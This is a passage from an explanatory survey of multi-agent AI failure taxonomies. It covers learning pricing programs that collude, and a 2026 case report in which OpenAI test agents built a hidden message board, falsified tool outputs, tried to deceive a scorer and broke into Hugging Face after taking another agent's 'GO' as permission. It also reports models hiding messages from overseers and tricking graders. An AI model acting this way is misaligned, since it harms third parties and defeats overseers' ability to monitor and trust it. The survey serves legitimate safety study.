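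More than one of these explanations could be partly true. As Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun the day, and analysts don't have the specifications of the programs that took part. Whether the crash counts as an accident or a security problem under the 2016 distinction also depends on which explanation is right. Sarao's deception belongs under security because he intended to mislead other traders. The fund's sale is closer to an accident, although the inquiry doesn't describe the fund's program as a learning system.

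### Learning sellers that punish price cuts

In *The Making of a Fly* case, nobody benefited from the high price. Learning programs can also raise prices in a way that makes all the sellers richer. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each used Q-learning to set a price in every round. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous round. For every remembered situation $s$ and price $a$, it kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of long-run profit, 3,375 estimates in all. After each round it updated one of them:

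$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the profit from the round, $s'$ the new situation, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The programs chose prices at random at first, and later mostly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no instructions to collude and could communicate only through prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

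$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning, $\pi^N$ its profit at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and $\pi^M$ its profit if the sellers acted as a monopoly. A competitive market has $\Delta=0$ and perfect collusion has $\Delta=1$. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

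Their demand formula makes it possible to calculate what this costs buyers. Suppose each unit costs $10 to supply and there are 100 potential buyers per round. Buyers' surplus is what the purchases are worth to buyers beyond what they pay. If both sellers charge the same price, the results are:

| Outcome | Price, about | Sellers' combined profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $14.70 | $446 | $715 |
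| Profit gain of 85% | $17.70 | $641 | $452 |
| Monopoly | $19.20 | $675 | $327 |

At a gain of 85%, sellers earn $195 more than under competition and buyers lose $263. The $68 difference is a net loss to buyers and sellers combined, because some people no longer buy a product they value above its cost.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. When one seller lowered its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old level. This resembles the tit-for-tat that LOLA agents learned, except that here the cooperation makes buyers pay higher prices.

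High prices could instead result from poor learning, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the high prices disappeared when collusion made no sense. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival, and their profit gain was small. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which made future punishment matter much less, cut the gain from over 80% to 16%. The gain rose slightly at still lower values, which the researchers attribute to a side effect on learning speed. In a closer study of one setting, both programs played a best response to each other in about half the runs, and on average a program lost only 0.2% of its possible profit by not playing a best response.

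The main objection is that the programs learn too slowly. At the midpoint of the tested settings, they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take 97 years for a seller that changed its price every hour, and about a year and seven months for one that changed it every minute. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this but note that prices started to rise much earlier. A real seller would also lose profit by trying random prices, and its competitors, costs and customers would change in the meantime.

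Some learning rules may not collude. In a review of the field, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which several standard learning methods reach the competitive outcome in certain markets where sellers choose quantities, and an argument that some apparent collusion comes from imperfect exploration. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) finds that Q-learning traders in simulated financial markets earn collusive profits through the threat of punishment in some conditions and through a shared learning bias in others. A regulator who looked only for punishment would miss the second mechanism, which also harms other traders.

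### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studies German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it responded to a competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

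Stations that seemed to have adopted the software raised their margins over wholesale cost by an average of 9%, but only if they had competitors nearby. If the software had raised profit without weakening competition, for example by predicting demand better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too.

Areas with exactly two stations give stronger evidence. Margins there did not change if only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it, which fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. This timing also weakens the objection that the simulations need long training, since real systems may start with better data and methods than a table of 3,375 unknown values.

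Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may differ in other ways. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict the station's own adoption. They could not see the programs, so the study doesn't show whether stations punished price cuts or whether the software learned at all. The evidence is stronger for the claim that adoption by competitors raised margins than for any particular explanation of why.

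### Language models as competing firms

A language model doesn't have to learn pricing from random trials, so the objection about training time largely no longer applies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues found collusion among such agents in 2024. The agents ran firms in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Given several products and a memory of earlier rounds, the agents divided the market without communicating.

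Two firms can both earn more by dividing markets between them. Suppose each can make two products at a cost of $10 per unit, and the price of each product is $100 minus the total number of units made of that product. If the firms compete in both markets, each makes 30 units of each product, the price is $40, and each firm earns $1,800. If each firm instead takes one product for itself and makes 45 units, the price rises to $55 and each earns $2,025. Neither firm needs to mention an agreement, because each can see from the other's output that its rival has left its market.

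Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could prevent this. They used six pairings of language models, three of which combined different models, and ran 90 trials under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents simply pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a separate program compared public market results with published rules and imposed penalties when it found evidence of coordination, but it did not rewrite the agents' decisions.

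Severe collusion occurred in 50% of trials without rules and in 5.6% with enforced penalties. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban alone brought no reliable improvement, and written bans did not stop the cheating in the coding experiments either.

The remedy depends on measuring collusion well. Firms may specialise for good reasons, such as lower costs, and an agent that learns which patterns trigger a penalty might collude in a way that avoids those patterns. The experiment had only two firms in each market and a supervisor with full access to the results, so it provides little evidence of how common such collusion is among deployed agents.

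### Whether high prices are an accident

The 2016 definition of an accident requires harm that the designer did not want, so high prices fit it poorly if the seller asked for profit and got it. They are also not reward hacking from the seller's point of view, because the score still measures what the seller cares about. A program would be hacking its reward if, for example, it raised recorded profit by shifting costs into the next quarter.

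The side-effects class fits better, since the seller's objective leaves out buyers, who lose more than the sellers gain in the calculation above. But the designer in Amodei and colleagues' vase example would have protected the vase if anyone had thought of it, while a seller may be quite content for buyers to pay more.

Whether the collusion is an accident therefore depends on how the company would likely respond to the facts. If it wanted only better forecasts and would switch the program off on learning that it punishes price cuts, the collusion is an accident and a side effect. If the company knows this and keeps the program running, the harm is no longer unintended. Under some later taxonomies, this question doesn't arise because collusion also includes cooperation that society doesn't want, whatever the designer thinks of it.

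Antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements between competitors, as Calvano and colleagues note, and the programs in their study made none. Recent US measures mostly concern software that competitors share. In 2024, the Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the company's use of such data. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The settlement and the California law probably would not cover two sellers whose separate programs each learned to punish price cuts.

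A regulator with access to the programs could look for punishment directly by forcing one program to cut its price in a simulation and recording how the other responds. But companies seldom disclose their pricing software, and a program that keeps learning may respond differently by the time the test is over.

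## Case report: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Investigators, unlike regulators of pricing software, could read most of what the agents wrote, including their reasoning.

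OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), came out the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Improvised communication during training

In May, OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. One of them, which OpenAI never intended to release, later carried out most of the attack. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but could fetch software from a shared store called Artifactory.

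On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the store became a message board. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they didn't have to break in. By May 26, agents had also found a way through the store to the internet.

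OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, an alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 4, heavy use by the agents made the store unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

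### From a request for help to an attack

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days, and reduced its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

Late on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a message in the rebuilt store asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, according to Wijk and colleagues. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

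Submitting that flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check transcripts for the intended method. The agents had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to make that check, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they did so "for no improvement on evaluation score."

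On July 9, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's actions. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. The next day, agents found flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets and began running their own commands on its servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. The agents ran code on 41 production workers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment.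 Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, after agents had gained control of part of its research infrastructure and triggered an alert. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

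OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its public model at the time, use tools in training or evaluation. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In a retrospective test, the monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

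### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The team had about 1,300 transcripts. To check whether the set was complete, it picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the set. The team estimates that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

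In at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%, agents falsified the recorded output of a tool. All the cases the team found were small tests of the technique, though the team could have missed larger and better-hidden ones. The two reports seem to conflict here, and neither explains the difference. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the false outputs appear in transcripts OpenAI supplied.

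OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the training in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The team could not query the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The team states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

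The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Agents running on the same model had joined the attack. When analyzing the transcripts, the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not state explicitly that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Errors that the model shared with the agents would be the hardest to find, as when a judge and a critic miss the same flaws.

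### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues had the model list the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the scorer worked, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
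| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Hugging Face gives a different motive, inferring that the agents were looking for the benchmark's reference solutions, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also writes that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The explanations overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer treated it. But many agents had already concluded that their task had no solution, so the scorer is the more plausible main target. Wijk and colleagues found that targeting the scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and that finding solutions or earlier attempts was the primary motive for about 30%.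 They did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but its interface offered no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the computer, changed the time and was also rewarded.

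This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this to using improvised channels.

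This account of how the habits arose is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The behaviour became more frequent during training, as one would expect if reward caused it, but that doesn't show how much of the July attack reward explains. Also, only OpenAI has examined the training records.

### Lessons in the weights and on the message board

The agents learned in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affects every later agent that runs on the model. In July the agents also learned from one another through messages and files, as the coding agents did, without changing the weights.

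OpenAI's repair in early July removed the messages but did not undo the research model's training, which had taken place while the first message board existed. The model's agents built a new board within two days of the evaluations restarting. This suggests that the model had retained the habit from training, although capable agents might have come up with the idea anyway.

Lessons on the board could outlast the agents that posted them, as the notes handed over on July 9 did. Techniques for falsifying tool outputs spread after agents posted ready-made code. After an agent reproduced the first successful attack on Hugging Face and posted the result, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

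Such lessons can also pass between models. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Retraining or removing one model would not have erased that material, so a developer has to clean up what its agents have left in shared storage as well as the model itself.

### The five classes applied to the incident

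By the 2016 definition, the incident was an accident because no person intended the harm. For Hugging Face it was also a security breach, and its defenders had to respond as they would to any other attack.

The July outage of OpenAI's software store is a clear side effect. It resulted from the agents' combined use of the store, and their task gave no weight to keeping it running. The harm to Hugging Face also lay outside the agents' objective, but the comparison with the robot and the vase is weaker here. The robot breaks the vase by accident, while the agents chose to break in as a means to an end. Many of them recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

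Reward hacking fits most of the facts, since the agents were trying to earn a pass without doing the task. It also covers the copied software library, which did earn a reward. But in July the agents aimed their extra effort at a scorer that they expected and that did not exist. Some agents risked their own score to help the others, either by trying to crash the program they were supposed to exploit or by ending their run so that a script could report how the scoring worked. Many of these agents thought they had little chance of passing anyway, but an agent that gives up its own score for the group is not hacking its own reward in the usual sense.

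The flag is an example of the scalable oversight problem because a program can check it instantly, but checking how an agent obtained it means reading a huge transcript. OpenAI already had monitors that could read agents' reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations. Staff had also seen warning signs in May and June without recognising what they meant. These failures, more than the effort of reading transcripts, explain why OpenAI missed the attack.

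As for safe exploration, Fortune (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and that the agents only simulated every destructive command to its cloud services. They explored a real company's systems with some caution but took more risks with their own sandboxes. One agent volunteered to try to force a reset and never came back, and others then warned everyone not to repeat the test. Sharing results let the group avoid repeating a dangerous experiment, a benefit separate learners lack, but it also let hundreds of agents repeat a successful attack.

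OpenAI describes the message board as a distributional shift because it had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool. But OpenAI also says that agents had used improvised channels in training and that training had reinforced this, so the board was only partly new to them. The clearer shift was that instructions came from another agent. One agent had paused because attacking Hugging Face went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

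None of the five classes describes agents that adopt one another's goals and accept one another's permission. An agent in the attack reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. The 2016 classes trace an accident to one system's objective or learning process, but this incident also arose from how the agents influenced one another. Later taxonomies classify unwanted cooperation of this kind as collusion.

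### Whether poor isolation and impossible tasks explain it

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks in a leaky sandbox and switched off the safeguards. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system followed its instructions.

The task data support much of this. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Most agents never reached the board. If OpenAI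 launched at least 20,000, the 1,200 participants were at most 6% of them.

The claim that the agents followed their instructions is harder to defend. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability and warned that other methods would fail. Some agents also refused to join under the same conditions. One read on the board about the attack and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." The first notes in May came from agents working on tasks unrelated to hacking, although those tasks were blocked too.

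In later tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. This suggests that the same kind of task need not lead to the same behaviour. Better isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would still have looked for ways to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* likewise argues that the central fact about the event is that a misaligned AI went rogue.

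In its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and now attributes it to models that turned to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. As of that update, the break-in was the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI had identified. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their own systems went rogue, so one company's faulty test set-up is unlikely to be the full explanation.

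How much the agents' cooperation added is less certain. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some experiments needed more than one agent, such as reporting on the scorer after an agent's run had ended. But a single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw that exposed the company's data, so one agent could get quite far. Running the same model on the same tasks with and without a message board would measure the difference, but outside researchers cannot do this while OpenAI withholds the model.

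## Later multi-agent taxonomies compared with the five classes

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues published a taxonomy through the Cooperative AI Foundation with three failure modes, none of which matches a class on the 2016 list. One of the three is collusion, in which agents cooperate where their designer doesn't want them to, for example by helping one another attack a company.

### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

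The failure mode depends on whether the agents' objectives are the same, partly different or completely opposed, and on whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with exactly the same objective fail to achieve it together. If two robots each try to use the only charging dock, their failure to share it would not count, because their objectives differ over which robot gets the dock. Agents are most likely to have identical objectives when one owner deploys them for one job.

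Conflict occurs when agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could be better for some of them and worse for none. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, the outcome is a conflict when some other possible outcome has payoffs $u'_i$ such that

$$u'_i\ge u_i\ \text{ for every agent } i,\qquad u'_i>u_i\ \text{ for at least one.}$$

Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Two suspects who each serve seven years when they could each have served two are in conflict in the sense that their outcome is not Pareto-efficient, although neither has attacked the other. Conflicts of this kind range from overfishing to war.

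Collusion is unwanted cooperation between agents. The agents need not intend it, and it need not be illegal. They also need not be rivals, since an agent could have the same interests as another agent whose work it checks.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. Agents with the same objective have no reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. More capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because they are better at pursuing a selfish advantage or hiding a forbidden arrangement. In a 2024 experiment, a model had to hide a message for another model in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-2 could not do it, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%. These results fit the prediction about collusion, but they cover only a few models, which are now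 old.

The seven risk factors are conditions that make such failures more likely. They overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete.

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't. A trading agent trained for profit learned to mislead other traders by manipulating a financial benchmark.
- Network effects: small changes in agents or their connections can change how the whole group behaves. When GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, its correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version.
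- Selection pressures: training and users' choices favour some behaviours over others. Over simulated generations, populations of Claude agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can produce feedback loops, cycles or sudden jumps, as in the crash of 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make believable promises, or may make threats that nobody can call off. The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead.
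- Emergent agency: a group can have abilities or goals that no member has. This is the only factor without a case study.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can combine agents or exploit the links between them. A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them each produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time.

### Driving models with different national rules

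To test miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. A vision model described pictures of a two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Given these descriptions, each copy chose a move, such as changing to the right lane. A run failed if their moves blocked the ambulance.

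The two specialised models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two base models without the extra training.

The researchers partly built in this result by teaching the models opposite rules and having them act without first agreeing on a side. They also note that real vehicles have more complex sensors and continuous controls. But the experiment does show a weakness in testing. Each model followed the right rule for its own country, and two models with the same rule would presumably have cleared the road, so tests within either country would have missed the problem.

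### The designer's error and the agents' objectives

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by whether the designer's process went wrong in the objective, in how often anyone could check it, or in the learning. In their classification, the driving failure is a distributional shift, since each model met a driver unlike those in its training. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how the agents' objectives relate. They class the same event as miscoordination because both models had the goal of letting the ambulance through.

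They also exclude alignment, the problem of making one system act as its owner wants, and any risk that arises in essentially the same way with a single system. Reward hacking therefore has no entry of its own, since a lone robot can do it, for example by pouring bleach down the drain.

The exclusion does not specify what counts as an agent's objective. In the threshold example from *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, three agents each raise their own metric but move further from the goal they share. They have miscoordinated only if their objective is that goal rather than the metrics. Likewise, two robots that warp a floor by mopping it on the same morning have miscoordinated only if their objective includes keeping the floor undamaged.

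Where the two differ, the table below uses the designer's goal. Each filled cell has one case.

| 2016 class | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion | Nearest risk factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Two robots warped a floor that one mopping would not have harmed. | Language models overfished a shared lake until the stock collapsed. | Learning sellers raised prices at buyers' expense. | Network effects: news articles lost accuracy through repeated rewriting. |
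| Reward hacking | Three agents raised their own metrics, and their shared goal fell. | Negotiation bots trained against a weak partner reached fewer deals with people. | A task-setting agent favoured one player to widen the score gap that earned both of them reward. | Selection pressures: competition in hide-and-seek rewarded box surfing. |
| Scalable oversight | GPT-4o rarely found the step at which a team of agents went wrong. | – | GPT-4 hid messages from an overseer. | Multi-agent security: a model tried to trick the model that graded it. |
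| Safe exploration | Agents that each steered part of one robot broke safety limits before learning them. | Two robots that explored too much settled for 1.5 each instead of 3. | OpenAI's agents shared the results of their attempts, so hundreds could repeat an attack. | Destabilising dynamics: a burst of exploration cut payoffs from 100 to 2. |
| Distributional shift | Driving models with different rules blocked an ambulance. | An agent used to cooperative partners scored far less among strangers who played safe. | An agent that had paused an attack resumed when another posted "GO". | Destabilising dynamics: many trading programs stopped together when prices passed preset limits. |

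The lake case comes from GovSim, a test in which 15 language models managed shared fish, pasture or pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In the grading case, a small model had read invented documents about how to manipulate language models. It tried to trick its grader in about 4% of cases when it believed the grader was another model, and never when it believed the grader was a person.

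### Gaps in both schemes

The empty cell shows a gap in the later scheme. In one of the debate experiments, a critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. The debaters competed, as intended, so they neither colluded nor miscoordinated. The case doesn't count as conflict either, because one debater's gain was the other's loss, which makes every outcome Pareto-efficient. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo fits none of the three modes for the same reason. The scheme can cover such weaknesses only under a risk factor such as security.

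Some harm to other agents also falls outside the definition of conflict. In the gridworld with one key, the second agent loses 90 points when the first leaves with the key, but the outcome is Pareto-efficient because the first agent would lose one point by returning it. The harm is an obvious side effect, yet it is not miscoordination, conflict or collusion unless the second agent could compensate the first for returning the key.

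Dangerous exploration has no entry of its own either. Hammond and colleagues mention exploration only as a setting that can shift a group of learners from one equilibrium to another. They do not separately discuss the danger of trying an unfamiliar action, perhaps because a single learner faces it too. But some actions are dangerous only in combination, and neither a single-agent test nor a classification by objectives would reveal them.

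The main gap in the 2016 list is that it omits conflict between agents whose designers made none of the listed errors. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from research on war. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100, the first would win a war with 60% probability, and fighting would reduce each country's payoff by 20. The expected payoffs from fighting are $0.6\times100-20=40$ and $0.4\times100-20=20$. If both trusted a simulator that made the first country win 60% of the time, they could run it once and give the territory to the simulated winner. Their expected payoffs would then be 60 and 40, so each would be 20 better off.

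Both countries want the right thing and neither is learning badly. They may still fight if one can't trust the other to accept the simulator's result, or if each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Clifton considers these the most plausible reasons for war between rational agents. The problem arises from how the agents interact, so correcting either one's objective or training data would not remove it.

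Clifton also makes a distinction that the broad category of conflict hides. Let $R$ be the payoff when both agents cooperate and $P$ when neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets $S$ and the other gets $T$. Then

$$\text{greed}=T-R,\qquad \text{fear}=P-S.$$

Greed is what an agent gains by defecting when its partner cooperates, and fear is the loss it avoids by defecting when its partner defects. In the prisoner's dilemma with sentences of one to eight years, both equal 1. In the cabinet game, greed is −1 and fear is 1.5. A robot that is sure its partner will come to the cabinet does better by going there too, so a believable message is enough to secure cooperation. A suspect who is sure the other will stay silent still gains by confessing, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty or a binding agreement. Both failures are conflicts under the 2025 definition, although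 they need different remedies.

### Other taxonomies before 2026

Clifton's research agenda concerns AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did, so it mostly covers large failures, such as war and extortion. In the same year, Dafoe and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* focused on the abilities agents need to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues contrast this approach with their own, which also covers undesirable cooperation.

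They describe two other works more briefly. Critch and Krueger (2020) analyse catastrophic risks in terms of delegation to AI systems and the responsibilities of those who delegate. This analysis centres on people, as the 2016 list does, whereas the 2025 scheme centres on agents' objectives. Altmann and colleagues (2024) study failures that emerge only when several agents interact, but do not focus on advanced AI.

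Cemri and colleagues (2025) based *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* on records of failed runs rather than theory. They analysed more than 1,600 runs from seven popular frameworks for building teams of language-model agents, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions; and inadequate checking of results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

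The first and third groups resemble the 2016 classes of wrong objectives and scalable oversight, and the second resembles miscoordination. However, the groups cover failed tasks rather than accidents, and a team may fail its task without harming anyone or do serious damage while completing it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that developers can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures to expect.

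Many general lists of AI risks omit interaction between agents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and found multi-agent risks in only 7% of the frameworks. Its entry on multi-agent risks covers agents' incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, and the structure of their connections, which can let failures spread. The entry therefore resembles a short version of the 2025 taxonomy. The Repository's separate classification of causes has a category for harm from interaction between a person and an AI system, but none for interaction between AI systems.

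### Schemes from 2026

Some recent documents adopt the 2025 terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the three failure modes alongside industry schemes that emphasise how faults spread, such as Google DeepMind's list of traps for AI agents. The traps include congestion, in which many agents overwhelm a shared resource, and cascades, in which agents amplify one another's actions.

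The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists coordination failures, conflict and correlated failures, in which agents built on the same model go wrong together. It found limited evidence of correlated failures in deployed systems. The later attack on Hugging Face partly fits the definition of a correlated failure because nearly all the agents ran on one model, but it happened during testing and the agents also copied one another.

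*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs the agents. One organisation may control them all, several organisations may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. This helps show which remedies are available. MACPO and a central shield both need one organisation in control, while the two leased robots could at best be governed by shared rules.

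Several of the failures that Reid and colleagues describe are multi-agent versions of the 2016 classes. Agents may degrade a shared resource while each pursues a reasonable goal. Reviewers may approve requests automatically because there are too many to read. A benchmark may lose its validity because the agents have changed the environment it was designed for. Reid and colleagues also describe a failure outside the five classes, which they call the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission persuades one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. The "GO" message in July was similar, except that neither agent had any permission to give.

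*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) extends the list more directly. Its ten risk categories cover destructive side effects, reward hacking and loss of oversight under other headings, and it adds multi-agent risks as a separate category. That category groups collusion with miscoordination, although collusion is too much cooperation and miscoordination is too little.

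More categories do not guarantee better measurement. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks from three of their single-agent categories and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They also found that hardly any of the 40 benchmarks they surveyed test robustness, which distributional shift threatens.

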